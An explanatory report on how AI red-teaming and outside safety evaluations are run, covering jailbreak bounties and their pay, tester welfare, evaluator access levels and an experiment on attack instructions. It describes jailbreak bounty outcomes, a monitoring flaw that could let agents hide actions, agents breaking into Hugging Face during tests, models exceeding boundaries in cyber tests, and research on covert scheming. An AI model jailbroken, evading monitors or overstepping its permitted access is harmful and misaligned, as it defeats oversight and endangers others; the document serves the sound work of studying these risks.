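At DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took 50-minute turns, choosing from a list of challenges against models from several companies. With the chatbots of that year, 50 minutes was often enough to draw out a false statement or a secret the model had instructions to keep. The event was also meant to show the public what red-teaming is, and short turns let more people in. But 50 minutes is about an eighth of the seven hours that Davies reported for some of the stronger models of 2025. The main problem with very short sessions is that everyone has to begin by learning the same basics, so 2,000 such turns, about 1,700 hours in total, are worth much less than the same number of hours from a few people.

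### A bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic's tests of a defence called Constitutional Classifiers show how long it can take to find difficult vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples that a model generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bug bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 800 people applied. Anthropic used another of its models to score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken models before. Only 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. So more than half of the people who passed the screening did little or no testing, and Sharma and colleagues don't say why.

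The participants had to find one jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the model answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model typically gave.

No report answered all ten questions. Participants sent in 113 reports, of which 85 were usable and nine answered more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, nobody got beyond six questions, even when all of one person's reports were pooled. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a programming error that let a little text through after the classifier had triggered. Anthropic found the report useful, although it wasn't what the bounty was for.

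Sharma and colleagues estimated that the participants worked about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They counted the stretches of time in which each person used the system and calibrated the result against a survey. Participants received $50 for answering the survey, and Anthropic told them the payment didn't depend on the hours they reported. The researchers still think people may have overstated their hours.

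In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the defended model to the public for a week, in a challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports that 339 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days of Anthropic's challenge. On the sixth and seventh days four entrants did, including a team of two with a universal jailbreak and another entrant whose method Anthropic judged borderline universal. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported that the defence held. The late successes fit the idea that testers need time to build on what they have learned, but prize money may also explain some of them. Anthropic offered none at the start, then on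 the third day announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Some of the successful entrants may have started or tried harder because of the money.

It is hard to tell from these two exercises whether a public challenge works better than an invited group, because the classifiers and the questions both differed. The prototype in the bounty was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and by the time of the public challenge Anthropic had reworked the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests. In both exercises, a handful of people produced nearly everything of value.

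### What a prize is worth to a tester

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the bounty for 4,720 hours of work, which is about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 at the ends of the confidence interval. The public challenge paid $55,000 for 3,700 hours, about $15 an hour. Both averages are low for skilled work, and the money was divided unevenly. In the public challenge, all of it went to the four winning entrants, including two who had missed the announced prizes but whom Anthropic decided to reward anyway. Two other people cleared seven of the eight levels and got nothing.

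OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biological safety questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI said it might give smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion.

If a tester thinks 40 hours of work would give her a 5% chance of winning the $25,000 prize, her expected earnings are $1,250, or about $31 an hour. She also has a 95% chance of earning nothing. Rivals lower her expected earnings, because only the first tester to succeed gets the prize. If 20 equally good testers each put in 40 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each is equally likely to be first, so her chance of winning falls to 3.2% and her expected earnings to about $800, or $20 an hour. With 100 such testers, they would fall to about $6 an hour.

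Someone who puts her chance of winning at one in a thousand can expect $25 for a week's work. She has little financial reason to apply, and doubling the prize would raise her expected earnings only to $50. Yet she might know a great deal about biology, or have an idea that would defeat two of the five questions. A discretionary award adds little incentive because she can't count on it.

The developer gets this work cheaply because the testers carry the risk of failure. In the example with 20 testers, OpenAI would pay about $16,000 on average for 800 hours of skilled work. If it instead paid $2,000 for each question answered, and each tester managed one, each would earn $50 an hour and OpenAI would pay $40,000. It would also learn which questions were vulnerable and how, even if nobody succeeded on all five.

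Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind, and a large prize for them attracts people who have private reasons to think they can win, perhaps because they already have a jailbreak that works on similar models. It also avoids paying for trivial findings. Prizes for partial results can be gamed, and even the Anthropic bounty had this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports contained long answers that touched on the expected topics but gave little practical help. They concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than broken the defence.

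The winner-takes-all rule is harder to defend. A developer wants to know about the second universal jailbreak as well as the first, because fixing one may not fix the other. The rule also gives testers a reason to keep a half-working method to themselves until they have perfected it, when the developer would rather hear about it early. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), from the previous year, was better in one respect. It guaranteed $10,000 to the first team to answer all its questions using several prompts, while the GPT-5.5 terms had no such prize. A real attacker could also use several prompts, so the prize covered a realistic threat as well as giving testers an easier goal.

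In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, while partial awards remained discretionary. Anthropic's top reward has also grown, from $15,000 in its first classifier bounty to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and $35,000 in its standing programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The standing programme pays for each new universal jailbreak, and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Testers no longer have to race to be first, but a narrow jailbreak still earns nothing.

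### Other ways of paying

Hourly pay suits work that will probably fail. Testers can spend a week on an unpromising idea without losing income, and the developer gets a record of what didn't work as well as what did. The Fable 5 bounty of June 2026 switched to hourly pay. But the developer also pays for idle hours, has to choose its testers carefully, and needs a way to check timesheets.

A fixed fee per task is simple and predictable, but testers earn the most by finishing fast, which is why some of Anthropic's crowd workers submitted nearly identical attacks in 2022. A fixed fee for a whole exercise would be less open to this, but it still gives testers no reason to keep investigating something odd they find in the last hour.

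Volunteers work for interest, reputation or amusement. People queued to test models at DEF CON, and Anthropic's public challenge offered no cash prizes for its first two days. Using volunteers costs little and reaches people who would never apply for a contract. But volunteers choose what they enjoy, and few would enjoy spending thirty hours checking a model's answers on pathogen storage. They also expect to be able to talk about what they did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so a tester who fails is not paid and cannot publish the work.

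Some programmes pay partly in kind. Anthropic gives members of its standing bounty free access to its most advanced model for authorised red-teaming, but some people may join for the free model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted attack queries in a later bounty only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might be using the access for something else. Without such a filter, a developer could overstate the number of red-teaming queries.

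### What keeps testers going

Gray Swan's contest platform, the Arena, keeps people testing by offering many small challenges. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated profile of the company, reports around 15,000 users. One user, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, attempted more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. That is less than $10 per challenge attempted, too little to motivate a well-paid engineer. Bettridge started because he found it funny to watch models fail, and later came to think the testing mattered.

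Besides getting the results of each contest, Gray Swan uses data from the Arena to train Shade, its automated attacker, and a filter that it sells to companies. Investors recently valued the company at $200 million. Gray Swan would be wise to share more of the proceeds with its testers, since they are helping to build a product and the platform depends on their goodwill.

An achievable first step seems to matter a lot. All 339 participants whom Anthropic counted in its public challenge had passed the first level, so each had succeeded at something before reaching the hard levels. When a prize requires answering every question in a fixed set, winning depends heavily on the hardest question, and developers may not know in advance which one that is. In the first classifier bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions, while only four answered the hardest. A small trial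 beforehand could reveal a question that almost nobody can answer, and the developer could then decide whether to keep it.

Feedback helps testers decide whether to continue. For most of the classifier bounty, Anthropic told participants which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once. In the public challenge, an automated grader judged each attempt. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on one question, though most people ran it again. Anthropic pointed out that feedback made the test easier than a real attack, because a criminal would have to follow a model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Feedback therefore keeps testers going and makes them somewhat stronger than the attackers they stand in for, which supports a developer's claim that the defence held.

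Testers also need an unchanging target to build on partial successes, so Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from its biology bounty on 27 July 2026, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only target, so anyone with a half-finished attack on the older model had to see whether it carried over to GPT-5.6.

Contact with the developer helps in a similar way. Anthropic explained to the bounty participants how the defence was built, and OpenAI's staff met regularly with UK AISI's testers. A tester who can ask whether a strange result is a real weakness or a broken test saves days. Developers can't easily give thousands of contestants this help, which is one reason a small group of well-supported testers may find more per hour than a large contest.

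### Disturbing material and fatigue

Red-teamers who look for security holes may see little upsetting material, but others spend their days getting a model to produce racist abuse, sexual violence or encouragement to suicide, then read the results to judge how bad they are. Unlike content moderators, who review what other people have posted, these testers have to think up the harmful requests themselves.

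*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a workshop on these problems. The organisers included Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's red-teaming work, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team. They cited research showing that repeated exposure to harmful content causes psychological harm in crowd workers and content moderators. But they wrote that few studies, if any, had examined red-teaming itself, partly because non-disclosure agreements hide so much of it. The case for protecting red-teamers therefore rested mainly on evidence from similar jobs. That evidence is enough to justify precautions, since the material is much the same and precautions are cheap, but it doesn't show how common the harm is among red-teamers or which of them are most at risk.

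Zhang and colleagues expected the hazards to depend on the terms of employment. Red-teamers may be permanent staff, contracted experts, crowd workers, volunteers or ordinary users. An employee can usually ask a manager for a different task or take sick leave, but a contestant working at home at night has no manager to ask. Confidentiality may make this worse, because testers may not be free to talk to friends about disturbing work. Anthropic's bounty terms also forbid participants to reveal one another's identities, which makes it harder for them to support each other outside the programme.

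The workshop's organisers asked how companies could build in safeguards, and suggested a toolkit of well-being activities for practitioners. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 says the company works only with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its contracts with them include wellness standards for crowd workers. The passage doesn't give pay rates or say what the standards require, so outsiders can't judge them. Sensible minimum terms would include a warning about the material before people sign up, the right to refuse a topic without losing pay, and permission to discuss the work with a counsellor despite the confidentiality agreement.

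Fatigue also affects the results directly. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge exchanged about 80 messages with the system per hour of work. After several hours at that pace, testers are likely to start repeating themselves, and the developer may mistake their tiredness for a strong defence. Software can take over much of the repetition. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, for automated testing of GPT-5.6, and planned to keep automated attacks running after release.

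How developers pay testers also affects whether they rest. When only the first success wins a prize, a tester who takes a day off gives rivals time to win it. Testers paid by the hour can stop when they run out of ideas and come back the next morning.

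## What testers are allowed to see and use

Skilled testers with plenty of time can still miss a problem if the developer gives them no way to reach it. Entrants in OpenAI's biology bounties write prompts and read the answers. If an attempt fails, they can't easily tell whether the model refused, a classifier blocked the answer, or the model didn't know it. When UK AISI's testers attacked ChatGPT agent, they had helpful-only models and selectively disabled defences, so they could check each explanation separately.

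### Which version of the model

Outside testers often start before the developer has finished the model. They work on a checkpoint, which is a copy saved during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint leaves the developer time to act on a finding, but further training may remove the problem or create a new one. Testers who get both versions can repeat their tests on the later one to see whether the results have changed.

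If a developer gives no access before release, outsiders can test only the commercial product, when the public can already use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and that limits on the number of queries may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

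Sometimes testers get a substitute, such as an older model with new safeguards around it. In Anthropic's first classifier bounty, for example, a prototype classifier guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such a test can show whether the classifier blocks forbidden material, but not how useful a stronger model's answers would be to a criminal. A stronger model may also understand disguised requests that the older one would have misread.

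### How testers reach the model

A chat window is enough for a tester who steers conversations by hand. Finding rare failures takes thousands of requests, which a tester can send with a script if she has access to a programming interface. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester limited to 300 queries will probably not see one.

Testers of agents also need suitable scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user with a question would. An agent's performance also depends on its scaffolding, and Charnock and colleagues note that changing this software can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. Testers with worse scaffolding than the product's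 users may therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

Letting testers retry from an earlier point matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time. If the tester can repeat each failed step once, that rises to about 90%. A criminal who could recognise the mistakes would also retry, so the higher figure may be the better guide to the risk.

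Some testers have access to more than the model's answers. Some can see log-probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word is. A tester can use these to calculate that a model would give a certain short answer one time in 10,000, which might otherwise take tens of thousands of queries to notice. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't. Researchers with access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can look for signs that it is hiding an ability.

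### Reasoning, documents and engineers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Seeing the raw text helps testers tell a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't, and it can reveal dangerous plans that never appear in the answer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models with this reasoning visible. METR's testers still had to judge how far to trust the reasoning, since it may leave out what drove a model's behaviour.

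Documents from the developer help testers interpret results. A tester who has read the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, won't mistake an instructed refusal for ignorance. Testers who know which dangerous subjects the training data covered can tell where to look. The developer's internal results can reveal gaps in its own tests. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This helped a little, but METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had run its tests.

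Engineers can explain things that nobody wrote down. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Engineers can also tell a tester that a strange result came from a misconfigured test, so the tester doesn't report it as a fact about the model.

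### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues proposed their taxonomy in January 2026 because companies, testers and regulators had no common way to describe access. It divides access into three aspects: the model, information about the model, and time.

Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box testers can query it and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box testers get limited access to the internals, such as log-probabilities, or can fine-tune the model. White-box testers have full access to activations and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. The researchers divide information into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, and grade the disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. They then combine the three aspects into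 levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the classifiers' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how internal tests worked | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
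| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

A strength in one aspect can partly make up for a weakness in another. Log-probabilities, for instance, help testers who are short of time by letting them reach a reliable figure with fewer queries. But a tester with three days can't read hundreds of pages of documents, and no documentation will reveal a backdoor that can be detected only by examining the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 now. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

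The scheme is weakest in how it handles time. Charnock and colleagues write that Level 1 testers won't have time to design their own tests, yet they give those testers the same minimum as Level 2, 20 business days, which they elsewhere say is long enough to design and debug tests properly.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, promise to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most testing methods. Evaluation teams should also receive the model's specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where these are needed for the risk and method. Signatories have to test whether their safeguards hold up under attack. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators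 should get the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's reasoning.

Apart from time, the Code leaves "appropriate" largely open. It may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and a company that follows best practice hasn't necessarily complied. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to their three levels, but that is their own interpretation. The Code doesn't specify, for example, which kind of model calls for access to log-probabilities or fine-tuning. A company could also argue that someone testing a model for cyberattack skills doesn't need to see the training data.

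Best practice also depends partly on what companies already do, because the Code defines it as the accepted practices that best assess and reduce the risk. A regulator could reject a common practice that plainly fails to do this, but will find it harder to call black-box access inadequate if no developer gives outsiders more.

### Days instead of weeks

The number of days testers have access to the model limits what they can do, however many people they have. Ten people can do 100 hours of work in two days, but they can't build a new test, fix it when it fails and run it again in that time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and basic prompting, which tend to find only obvious problems.

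In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o for several months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation shortens the time needed to run an existing test, but it helps much less when testers need to work out what a new kind of model can do.

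*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, in which miclchen compiled a list from published reports, shows that OpenAI was not the only developer to give testers little time. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week in early 2025. That September, UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks in November.

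SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. That was six weekdays, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. SecureBio used its own biology evaluations, so a week may have been enough to run them, but it would have left little time to investigate a surprising score.

An assessor can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the organisation's tests for deceptive behaviour, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Declining is more honest than giving a confident report based on thin evidence, and it gives readers no reassurance to quote.

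### Assessors inside the company

Testers who stay at a company for weeks or months don't have to fit their work into the last days before a launch, and they can examine systems that customers never use. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. That summer OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each send one researcher to do something similar.

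CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. One of the flaws they found could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Someone who could only query the model would have had little chance of finding it, because the flaw was in the monitoring software.

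A shorter visit worked less well. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

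In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic moved first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that the company had begun giving a METR team such access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the team has six people, who receive company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

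METR's place at the top of a three-tier scheme is unusual so far. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions, and it began by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest.

A separate METR project at Anthropic, begun before the September promise, shows what testers can do with long access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

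METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders with only the released models wouldn't have had the same evidence for that estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic also removed most of the best evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

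### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post, quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined job. A team of six will spend four months within OpenAI investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess the claims that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and access to researchers who can answer questions.

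METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints from the run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those bounds. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

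Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour after its main training. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work may partly provide the white-box testing that Charnock and colleagues found missing, but it is closer to a technical service than an independent check because OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience.

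ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI may provide source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Critics replied that this was still far less access than an employee has. According to Von Arx, as reported by Boise State Public Radio, only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

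The list seems a more serious restriction than the lack of Slack access. An engineer who thinks a safety test was botched may not want to talk if the company has to know about the conversation. thezvi adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, which could make others more cautious. He also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

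### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell noted that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them. Evaluators who can see everything an employee sees also have as much to read as an employee, and Krell expects six people to spend most of their effort keeping up. He calls conclusions about the areas they never reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

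He is right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but a few people can do a lot with a narrow question, as the three-week exercises on agent monitoring showed. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months for four claims, or six person-months per claim. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site to cover everything. Readers can judge the coverage if assessors state which systems they examined. More assessors would help too, and Krell suggests that Anthropic add them as its models become more capable.

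AI agents can read more than six people can, but their analyses can't be relied on without checking. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Checking them takes up some of the time the agents save.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about leaks. A tester who can fine-tune a model and probe its classifiers learns how to defeat them, and her notes would be useful to an attacker. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Assessors who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass trade secrets between them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also gave a safety reason for holding back METR's evidence on the pace of research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown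 Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what is speeding up the research could show others how to go faster.

Some of the danger comes from the tests themselves. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards. Also in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys to publicly available models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would reasonably ask about these incidents.

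Most proposed remedies control how testers get access, so that developers don't have to refuse it. Testers can fine-tune a model or read its log-probabilities through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. For the most sensitive material, they can work on site with company devices, as the OpenAI pilot required. Accounts can expire automatically and show testers only what they need, and logs can record which files they open. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups of its own staff. These measures make leaks less likely and easier to trace, but they don't make them impossible.

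Evaluators also need privacy, because a developer that sees their private test questions could train its next model on them, and the test would then measure very little. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that privacy must protect both sides. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer whose contents neither party can inspect, could in principle allow a confidential test on a confidential model. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still cumbersome and that enclaves need all parties online at once.

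Staff time also limits what testers can see and use. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions, build special versions of the model and supervise visitors, often while colleagues are finishing the same model for release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything from scratch. Longer agreements should also help, because a team that stays for four months has to learn the company's systems only once.

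## How the developer's instructions shape what is found

Even when testers have good access, the developer largely decides what they try. Its staff choose the risk areas, usually before outside testers join, and write the instructions, which may include example tasks, definitions of harm and rules about what not to do. Some also coach testers on how the model and its safeguards work, or give feedback during an attack. Any of these can change the findings, even if the model, the testers and the testing time stay the same.

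### What developers tell testers

In 2022 Anthropic told its crowd workers to "make the AI behave badly". It encouraged them to be creative and suggested four topics, including asking for help with a crime. The year before, researchers at Meta had set crowd workers the narrower task of getting a chatbot to use offensive language, which the researchers defined as hate speech, personal attacks or profanity. Workers had to avoid clearly offensive wording themselves and keep each message to 30 words.

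The organisers of an even narrower exercise at KAIST, a South Korean university, asked testers to elicit harmful stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the universities outside the Seoul area, and recruited people who had faced such stereotypes. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that 20 participants, working for 45 minutes each, made 82 attempts, of which 52 (63%) succeeded and 14 were ambiguous. That success rate is high, but the testers already knew the one thing they were looking for, so it describes only how the model handles a single prejudice.

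*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a November 2026 paper led by Michael Feffer, reviews 228 exercises, including these three. Of the 228, 38 used human testers and 190 used automated attackers. Their instructions varied along these thirteen dimensions.

| Dimension | Range across the exercises |
|---|---|
| Risk area | Any harmful behaviour, or a single field such as medicine |
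| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, a brief gloss, or criteria for each category |
| Expertise | No requirement, up to licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window, up to programming access to a working agent |
| Conduct | Forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethical limits |
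| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting jobs |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack |
| Format | Free-form reports or fixed templates |
| Resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, with or without a cap on queries |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester alone |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to public spirit |

Organisers often tell human testers what they mustn't do, such as deleting a client's data. But they commonly tell automated attackers to disregard ethical and legal limits, probably because the attacking model might otherwise refuse the task.

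Some rules for human testers also exclude useful attacks. One contest gave no points to submissions that took more than a set number of turns, and Anthropic's 2022 workers weren't allowed to cover several topics in one conversation. Such rules make the results easier to compare and review, but a limit on turns excludes the long conversations in which human attackers do best, and which criminals are free to use.

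The software that testers use can have a similar effect. Ahmad and colleagues note that an interface resembling ChatGPT encourages exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers testers toward specific tasks. In the interviews behind *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people trained in reinforcement learning treated red-teaming as a search through unknown territory, while those with a background in natural language processing thought of it in terms of familiar classification tasks. Testers with different training could therefore also approach the same instructions differently.

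### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer's team also used automated attackers to test whether instructions make a measurable difference. They started with five templates written for exercises by Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each one to target harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm.

The researchers also varied how precisely the instructions named the risk. For physical harm, the least precise version named only that risk, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise added a request for a recipe for a particular poison. Five templates, three risk areas and three levels of precision gave 45 sets of instructions.

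A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set. An established automated method refined the attacks, and the team ran them against five target models whose weights anyone can download. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 6 or more as a success.

The researchers analysed the results with a generalized linear mixed model, here a form of regression that predicts the log-odds of an attack succeeding, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of success. The predictors were the instructions' precision, length, examples and definitions of harm. The model also gave each risk area, template and target its own baseline, so that an unusually weak target, for example, wouldn't distort the estimated effects of the instructions.

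| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision of the risk | Low 0.183, medium 0.161, high 0.173 |
| Length | Short 0.180, medium 0.149, long 0.192 |
| Examples | With 0.217, without 0.144 |
| Definitions of harm | With 0.151, without 0.187 |

All four properties had statistically significant effects. Length was the strongest predictor, while definitions only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.042).

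The effect of more precise instructions differed between risk areas, which the averages do not show. Attack success fell steadily as instructions about autonomy and physical harm became more precise. For psychological harm, it fell from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227, which accounts for the whole recovery in the average. Against GLM-5.2, one of the better-defended targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% did when they named loss of life or the poison.

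The researchers' explanation is that naming a severe harm directs the attacker to the requests the model is best defended against, while a broad instruction lets the attacker avoid them. Developers who ask testers only about the worst weapons may therefore conclude that the model resists requests involving physical harm in general, when the testers have tried only the best-defended ones.

The team is more tentative about the other results. Short instructions may leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, and long ones may supply enough context to build a good attack, while medium ones may restrict it without helping much. An example may give the attacker a pattern to copy. A definition may trigger refusals, and if those come from the attacking model, the effect won't carry over to human testers.

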